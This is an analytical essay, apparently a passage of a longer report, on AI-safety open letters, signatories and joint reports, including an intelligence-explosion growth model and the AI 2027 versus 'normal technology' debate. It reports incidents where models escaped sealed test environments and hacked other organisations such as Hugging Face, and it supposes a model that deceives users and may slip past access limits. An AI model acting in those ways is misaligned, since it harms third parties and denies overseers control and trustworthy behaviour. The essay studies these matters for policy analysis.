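Even the signatories read the text in different ways. The Decoder reports that Russell described it as not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On his reading, the demand is closer to level 3, binding conditions before training or release. Under level 3, a company could get permission for one system by presenting its evidence to a regulator. Under the statement's wording, nobody could build superintelligence until scientists in general agreed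 that it was safe and the public wanted it. The signatories did not say what share of scientists would count as a broad consensus. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers split almost evenly over whether AI should develop faster, slower or at its current speed, so a strict threshold could make the ban last for decades.

### Tools for slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development.

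They asked the government to act because they believed no company or country could slow down alone without losing ground to rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this with a term from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories each gain 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one slows down, it gets nothing and its rival gets 4. Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of 3. An agreement that each can check and enforce would remove the advantage of racing, and the signatories wanted governments to develop the tools for one.

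Amodei, Clark and Pachocki signed the letter, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. This support from employers makes the letter better evidence of what companies will accept than of what their employees would say against company policy.

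Gold's headline also makes the letter seem stronger than it is. The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) puts it, not for a slowdown now. This is preparation for level 4. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Mowshowitz credits this distinction for much of the letter's success. He also notes that the organisers wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause, as earlier campaigners had, and did not spell out the full danger to human survival. People could therefore sign without believing it was time to slow down.

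*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), recorded 1,134 signatories on the day of publication. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The software developer Willison later gave a total of 1,324. These numbers are impressive but hard to interpret, because the organisers of a letter learn only who agreed to sign. AI Impacts, by contrast, knew how many researchers it had emailed and could report that about nine in ten did not reply. Anthropic staff accounted for 47% of the launch-day signatures, although Google and Meta have many times more employees. A Google engineer who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about a manager's reaction or never heard of the letter. Worry about reactions was probably common, since 267 signatories withheld their names from the public list.

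### Sealed test environments and a public register

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report, links the letter to incidents in which models escaped poorly sealed test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that Russell also signed and puts the number of signatories at 463. On 19 October, InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*, a Greek news report, gave the total as 499.

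The signatories made three recommendations, which dpa-AFX quotes:

- Organisations that develop, use or test such models should immediately adopt stronger containment and should start by air-gapping them, which means cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks.
- An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should standardise safer ways of giving models outside access and keep a record of containment failures.
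- Organisations must report security incidents that involve such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

Air-gapping a test environment falls under level 1 (ordinary engineering and product safety). Reporting to an outside body falls under level 2 (disclosure and outside testing), although the scientists wanted to make it compulsory. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House a few weeks earlier, and according to CNA, the scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. To reach level 3, the proposal would have to let the body forbid a company from connecting a model until it met the standard, and the three recommendations do not give it that power.

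LeCun did not sign, and CNA reports that he has blamed the recent incidents mainly on engineering failures, not on an existential risk from AI. Much of the letter fits that view. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the signatories as calling the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented. But they also wanted more research on alignment. InfoCom reports that they asked developers to limit what connected models may do, because nobody can yet predict reliably when a model will pursue goals its makers did not intend. LeCun could agree that the engineering was bad and still reject the claim about unintended goals, or object to an international body. CNA does not quote his reason for not signing.

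The next day, Hassabis told a conference in Dublin that some sort of international standards body would eventually be needed, which is close to the scientists' second recommendation. He wanted the body to be nimble and its certification to be proportionate to the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. The scientists wanted high-assurance containment immediately, so they differ from him more on urgency than on the need for such a body.

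### Where support falls away

The table shows which of the five texts each of six people signed. Only employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so its list of signatories is not evidence of what Hinton, Bengio, Russell or LeCun think of it.

| | Pause, March 2023 | Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Superintelligence ban, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Containment letter, October 2026 |
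|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of care | 4 | None named | 5 | Preparation for 4 | 1 and 2 |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not eligible | Signed |
| Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not eligible | Signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Not eligible | Signed |
| Amodei | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | No report of a signature |
| Altman | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Helped shape the wording | No report of a signature |
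| LeCun | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not eligible | Did not sign |

Amodei and Altman supported a shared concern and a request for preparation, but neither a pause nor a ban. What each text demanded may not be the only reason, because AI also changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which probably made preparations easier to support. The two texts of 2023 are a better comparison because they came out only ten weeks apart. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Hinton had not signed the letter calling for a pause, but they all signed the later one-sentence statement, which proposed no remedy. Hinton had left Google that May and was freer to speak, but he had also objected to the pause on practical grounds.

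A more specific text can be easier to sign. LeCun, who would not sign a general sentence about extinction, signed a 2024 letter on the use of AI to design proteins, The Decoder reports. The 131 people who had signed by the time of that report promised to avoid dangerous research and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. The letter dealt with a danger LeCun accepted, the misuse of biology, and proposed an easy precaution against it. The extinction statement was harder for him to sign because it required a belief about superhuman AI that he does not share.

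### What a text gains by leaving out remedies

Hendrycks kept the 2023 statement to one sentence so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely risks and the best solutions could all sign it. If people sign only when they agree with every item, adding a measure will not attract more signatories and may lose some. Suppose a text lists five measures, each acceptable to 80% of possible signatories. If their opinions on the measures are independent, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, will accept all five. The actual loss would be smaller because opinions tend to go together, and a person who wants audits probably also wants incident reports.

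The Center for AI Safety also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that people know a fact and know that others know it too. According to Courthouse News, Hendrycks said that many researchers had been discussing their fears only privately. If 500 researchers would each speak up only once they were sure that 100 colleagues agreed, all of them could stay silent for years. A public list solves this problem even without a proposal.

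The drawback is that the sentence can't settle what should happen next. The head of a laboratory can sign it and then start a larger training run without contradicting himself. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 1% can sign it as readily as one who puts it at 50%, so a signature doesn't show how strongly the signer believes it. Signing also requires almost no sacrifice, so it reveals little about what a person would give up to reduce the risk.

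### Two signatures on the same request

*Pacing the Frontier* states a goal, so it is less vague, but people still signed it for incompatible reasons. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people must coordinate to slow a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion if they are to survive. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that he signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one in a crisis.

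Invented numbers can illustrate Sawyer's position. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a disaster will lead governments to slow AI down, whether or not anyone has prepared. An improvised slowdown would do 60 units of net harm, and a well-planned one 20. Preparation therefore prevents 40 units of harm in a quarter of cases, an average of 10. If preparing does 2 units of harm itself, it is still worthwhile, even for someone who expects every slowdown to do net harm. For Gao, the main benefit is the slowdown itself, which nobody can carry out without the tools.

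Their comments suggest that they would disagree about when to use the tools. If governments built them and proposed to use them at once, Gao would have good reason to agree, but Sawyer would probably refuse, because he would then face the drawbacks of a slowdown for certain and not just in an emergency. If governments held the tools in reserve until a disaster happened, Sawyer would have what he signed for, but Gao would probably object that the race was still going on.

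Other signatories could withdraw their support over different details. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Gao might support a treaty with a large inspectorate, while Achiam might not. The 1,324 signatures are therefore good evidence of support for studying and building such tools, but not for any particular one.

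### Do the letters distract from present harms?

Some researchers refused to support the pause letter because they thought it drew attention to the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered it within days in a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They argued that talk of imaginary powerful minds adds to the hype about AI products and distracts from the companies that make them. They were concerned about exploited workers, the use of people's data without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Mitchell, then an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, added that ignoring current harms is a privilege some people don't have.

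When the extinction statement drew similar criticism, Hendrycks replied that society can manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI and start addressing possible catastrophes at the same time. Cheddar reports that he compared the signatories to nuclear scientists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. He also said that nobody was claiming ChatGPT or GPT-4 posed such dangers, which partly answers the charge of hype.

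Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether worry about AI catastrophe displaces worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read news headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that readers don't simply trade one worry for the other. It doesn't show whether parliaments and funding bodies do, since they have limited time and money and may have to choose.

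The charge of hype is harder to test, because the same sentence can be both a sincere warning and good publicity. When employees write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, investors may well see a reason to buy shares, and many of the signatories own equity. But the same employees also asked for tools that could one day restrain those companies, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to raise the share price.

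Both objections mostly don't apply to the containment letter of October 2026, which concerns break-ins that had already happened. Hugging Face was one of the victims, and the signatories blamed the companies' security practices. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* lists Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had also signed the extinction statement, among the signatories. Even in 2023, the two camps shared some proposals. The pause letter recommended systems that help people tell real media from synthetic, and Gebru and her co-authors wrote that they agreed with this recommendation but objected to the story of future superhuman minds around it.

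## What researchers wrote in joint scientific reports

People asked to sign an open letter usually accept or refuse a finished text. People who write a scientific report together have to agree on which evidence counts and how to word their doubts, so a joint report shows more of their shared reasoning. But it involves far fewer people than an open letter, and a word such as "could" can still hide large differences in how likely they think an event is.

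In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI may soon speed up its own development so much that governments should prepare now. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Barto, Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who is also Meta's vice president of AI research, is another author, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment, as InfoCom reports. LeCun did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

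Press coverage sometimes dropped the authors' "could". Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote that according to the paper, self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, although he added later that the authors consider it far from certain. The authors give no probability for it.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Ord (2026) recounts Good's reasoning in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of advances occurring in months or less.

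They concentrate on software, which includes algorithms, training data and the code that runs experiments. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

Making AI systems better and faster at research has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Older technologies had similar loops. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, for example, but people still did much of the work, and their hours limited the pace. If AI did all of the research, every software advance would speed up the whole process.

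Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives a workforce of 20 million. The token count could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers frontier companies now employ. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

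### Four frictions

Diminishing returns are the best-studied obstacle. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers because the easier discoveries were made first. Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues think AI research could overcome diminishing returns, and their main calculation, described below, concerns how.

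A shortage of computing power or data could also hold progress back. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Wu, who found that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments can mislead researchers about large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

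The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by training models on problems with checkable answers. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics because its results are also easy to check. Chan and colleagues agree that AI research gives quick feedback, but they note that fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments. AI also needs many more examples than a person does, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that fixing this will probably require new methods. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it becomes superhuman at medicine.

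Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Suppose AI did 90% of the research work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed. Research would go only ten times faster, however good the AI became. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote that study and are also among the 22, so it is not an independent check.

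Finally, some steps take time. A training run can last three months or more. Developers could keep improving a model after its main training, or make training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either would help.

### The returns to research effort

The calculation concerns only diminishing returns. It builds on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 analysis by Davidson and Daniel Eth, another of the 22. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

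dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they make less than that because they partly get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find further improvements as the software gets better.

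Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. When r is below 1, the AI workforce can't grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress slows. When r is 1, the two effects cancel out and software quality keeps doubling at regular intervals. As long as r stays above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table illustrates this with λ set at 1 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months.

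| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 2.3 months |

Chan and colleagues took empirical values of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

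Chan and colleagues averaged the three subfields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. The authors assumed 4.5 months for the first doubling, because software improvements have recently doubled the efficiency of training about that often. They then rounded up to nine doublings and added the times together:

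4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

About a year and a half after full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so advances that now take a year would take about five weeks.

### The assumptions behind the result

The 17 months begin on the day AI takes over all AI research, and the calculation does not predict when that will be. The authors also leave out every friction except diminishing returns, although they reviewed the evidence and could not rule out the others.

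Even the estimate of r is uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would slow down. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years Ho and Whitfill studied, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimate too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

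The speed of the acceleration also depends on λ. The value of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means doubling the workforce multiplies progress by 2.6. Ord gives 1 as the usual upper limit, since researchers who work at the same time duplicate some effort. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months, which would still be very fast but give governments more than twice as long to react.

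There is some evidence for a low λ. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reviews experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. He concludes that extra agents solve more problems faster but add little when the problems get harder, and that the gains may stop altogether. He also says there is less experimental data than he would like. If he is right, 20 million artificial researchers would be much less useful than you might expect from their number.

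Ord's main criticism concerns what he calls the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In the example, all later doublings would fit into about 19 months, after which A would be infinite. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

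The problem appears long before infinity. In the example, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days. If developers needed three months to train each new model, they would have to make it about 64 times better than the last one to keep that pace. They might avoid this by improving models between training runs, but nobody has shown that they can do so at that scale. Ord thinks growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, and expects this period to end when developers can't shorten the generation time further.

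Critics also disagree with Chan and colleagues about how close AI is to being able to keep accelerating progress without more human labour or computing power. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached that point, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI caused most of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This supports the claim that AI can speed up AI research, but does not show that the acceleration would continue if the company stopped adding chips and people.

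According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also consider an explosion less likely, because they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But progress can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and in Chan and colleagues' example progress accelerates even though β is 1.01.

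### Three requests to governments

Chan and colleagues argue that the possible harm from an explosion is large enough to justify preparing for it, though they do not claim that one is certain or even probable. They describe three dangers. First, new threats could arrive faster than society can build defences. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Second, researchers who leave more of the work to AI could lose the chance to notice faults and the skill to correct them. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example of agents acting outside their intended limits. Third, a government or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, which would be an extreme concentration of power.

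Their three requests reach different levels on the scale of care.

| Request to policymakers | Examples | Level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how far companies have automated AI research | Compulsory reports to governments and auditors; independent evaluators inside companies | 2 |
| Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion | Sealed test environments; safety conditions for further development; limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period | 1, 3 and 4 |
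| Prepare society for the effects | Emergency plans; medical defences against biological attacks | None, because governments would do most of the work |

The authors call all three requests urgent, but they present most of the specific measures as options that policymakers "should consider", so a co-author need not believe that governments should adopt every one. Pachocki and Clark had asked for tools to control the pace of development when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Two months later they co-authored a paper that also raises compulsory reporting and binding safety conditions. Hinton and Bengio, who had supported a ban on superintelligence in 2025, accepted a text that does not ask for one. The paper therefore shows what all 22 authors could accept, though some of them want more.

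The request for ways to slow AI down has met the most resistance. Noahpinion argues that if an explosion is possible, halving the speed of progress would only postpone it, perhaps from 2032 to 2037, and that alignment research could not keep up once the explosion began. Five years could still be valuable if researchers used them to improve oversight or negotiate a treaty. The objection is also weak against compulsory reporting, which would help show whether an explosion is possible. Companies hold most of the data needed to estimate r properly, such as how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse a badly designed mechanism to hold back every company except its favourite.

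Even a critic of the current alarm supports keeping people in charge of AI research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes the debate about self-improving AI as oversimplified. Its writer, who works at OpenAI but gives only his own views, fears that the debate will lead to bans on useful work. He nevertheless supports worldwide laws and norms to keep AI development under real human control. He rejects much of the case for slowing down, but he could agree with Chan and colleagues that no company should hand its research over to machines.

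### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on a much wider range of opinion. Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which the British government's science department published in February. More than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of a panel that advised the writers.

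Hinton and Russell contributed, and so did Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much more sceptical about predictions of superintelligence. Other contributors include the economist Daron Acemoglu and three scientists who work in China, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng. Six contributors, including Bengio and Hinton, also wrote the paper on the intelligence explosion.

In the 2024 interim edition, the writers said that contributors still disagreed on several questions, both minor and major. Where experts disagree, the writers describe the competing views and the evidence for them. They make no policy recommendations, so readers can't tell from a contributor's name on the report how much care that person thinks AI development needs.

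The 2026 edition treats some findings as settled. AI had improved quickly at mathematics, programming and working without supervision, but its abilities remained uneven. Tests before release did not reliably predict how a system would behave in use. Chan and colleagues cite the same report as finding that nobody can yet rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems. These findings support more and better testing, whatever a reader believes about the risk of extinction.

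Some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, and others take the possibility very seriously. The writers judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities this would require, though they were improving in relevant areas. They finished the report before the incidents of summer 2026, so it cannot show whether those incidents changed any contributor's mind.

The writers consider three courses plausible through 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its current rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Almost any outcome would fit this range, which makes it a poor forecast but a more useful record of what such a varied group was unwilling to rule out. The range includes both a plateau and an intelligence explosion, just as the estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

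### Chinese and Western scientists

The explosion paper has 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese institution as an employer. Other joint texts are therefore better evidence of what Chinese and Western scientists agree on. One is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, which Yao, Zhang and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University wrote with Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others.

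In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from several countries, including China and the United States, met in Singapore. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose authors include Bengio, Russell, Song, Xue and Zhang. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They also looked for topics on which competitors would gain from sharing results. For example, a better method for detecting dangerous behaviour helps both China and the United States, and neither loses much if the other has it too. But like the majority support for safety research in the surveys, this consensus goes little beyond level 1.

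The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, have produced stronger demands. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and others proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked for outside evaluation of advanced systems before release and for red lines that countries could verify. These demands reach level 2, and level 3 if a failed evaluation would block a release.

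The red line on self-improvement applies directly to the process that Chan and colleagues described two and a half years later. But companies can automate research gradually, and the wording doesn't make clear how much human involvement it requires. If a person approves a plan and AI does all the remaining work, readers could disagree about whether that counts as human approval and assistance or is only a formality. An inspector would need to know how much of the work people still understood and could stop, which is close to the information Chan and colleagues want companies to report.

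These texts show that some leading scientists in both countries share concerns about human control and want similar research. They are weaker evidence of what other scientists think, because Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang repeatedly appear as authors or signatories. The texts also don't bind any government. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would completely reject any globalist plan to control AI, according to InfoCom.

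## What opponents agreed on when they wrote together

The paper on intelligence explosions came from scientists who all thought governments should prepare for one. A text by declared opponents is a harder test of agreement, because each side can strike out any sentence that helps the other. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay published in the magazine Asterisk on 12 November, lists eleven points that two rival groups accept. The groups expect similar things of the next few years and very different things after that, but they want several of the same precautions now.

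### Two outlooks

Both groups published their main texts in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. It is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and progress then accelerates sharply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think AI could transform the world within a decade, perhaps producing superintelligence and swarms of solar collectors around the sun. Slow institutions are a smaller obstacle in the scenario than in most forecasts. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, which compares the two outlooks, the American and Chinese governments in the scenario set up special economic zones that remove some of the usual barriers.

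Narayanan and Kapoor answered a different question in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, not minor. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a phrase quoted in the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*. They divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Narayanan's slides on the work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as the example. Researchers develop language models, companies build code editors with them, individuals start to make simple apps, and society eventually adapts to software that people tailor to themselves.

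Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. They conclude that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep growing fast. They therefore do not think a disappointing new model supports their view or an impressive one refutes it.

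Both sides can cite Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. In 2021 he wrote a story about the years up to 2026, and Collier (2026) called its predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that his predictions about the technology were accurate, but they say he mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong, which he conceded in a discussion with one of them. They would expect this pattern from their four stages, though one forecaster's record is slim evidence for a theory of technology.

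The joint essay records where two complete and incompatible outlooks happen to overlap, rather than proposing a compromise between them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a consistent middle position exists, because each outlook rests on its own account of how technology changes society. They say that if they turn out to be wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. Half a year later, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still presented the choice between the two outlooks as the fundamental question about AI.

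### How they came to write together

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, attended. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft from his conversations with both groups, and the others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied it represented their views.

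This procedure encourages cautious wording, because the easiest way to settle a dispute over a sentence is to weaken it until nobody objects. Several of the forecasts describe an outcome only as "possible" or as one that would not greatly surprise anyone.

### The eleven points

Five of the points are forecasts. AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Most existing benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, will soon be too easy to be useful. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, though, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade. Finally, AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

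Both groups think alignment is unsolved for current systems. They expect AI to remain misaligned on the present course, often in ways that tests do not detect. They therefore want developers to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to have safeguards that would work even if alignment failed.

The remaining five concern policy:

- Nobody should let current AI systems make important decisions or control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or whole companies.
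- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow the industry.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

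Most of the requests are at level 2 on the scale of care, disclosure and outside testing. The ban on AI control of critical systems is stricter because it rules out certain uses completely, but it would not stop a company from training or selling a model. The eleven points include no request for a slower pace. The fourth policy point even favours wider use, partly because defenders could learn to use AI against cyberattacks and other threats.

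### Agreement on an "if"

The first two forecasts depend on what strong AGI means. Kapoor and colleagues describe it as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. This definition is more demanding than those in most surveys.

Before strong AGI, the argument goes, people who lose one task to a machine can usually move to another. Similarly, automating one part of AI research leaves the next part as the bottleneck. A system that adapts better than people would take over the next task too, so people could no longer rely on moving to it. Both groups accept this reasoning, but they can still disagree about how likely such a system is.

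They disagree about the condition. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory by scaling up language models. They think it would take a long exchange with the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. The dispute is therefore mainly about causal premises, which *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, separates from definitional, factual and moral ones. The two groups seem to be much closer on the moral premises.

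The most useful part of the agreement is Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade. Few participants in the AI debate say so clearly what would prove them wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their guide that people may not know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that AI could stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives. The two groups could therefore look at the same system in 2031 and disagree about whether the condition had been met.

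### What each side means by the same sentence

Both groups say that alignment research is important and that developers also need other ways to control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as helpful but expect most protection to come from the other controls. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept this for weaker systems, but expect the other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

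Suppose auditors find that a new model sometimes deceives its users, but that the limits on its access to money, networks and other software still work. Both groups support such an audit and would want the finding published, but they haven't agreed on what should follow from it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably treat the result as a success for control, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen would have reason to see it as a warning that the model after next might get past the same limits.

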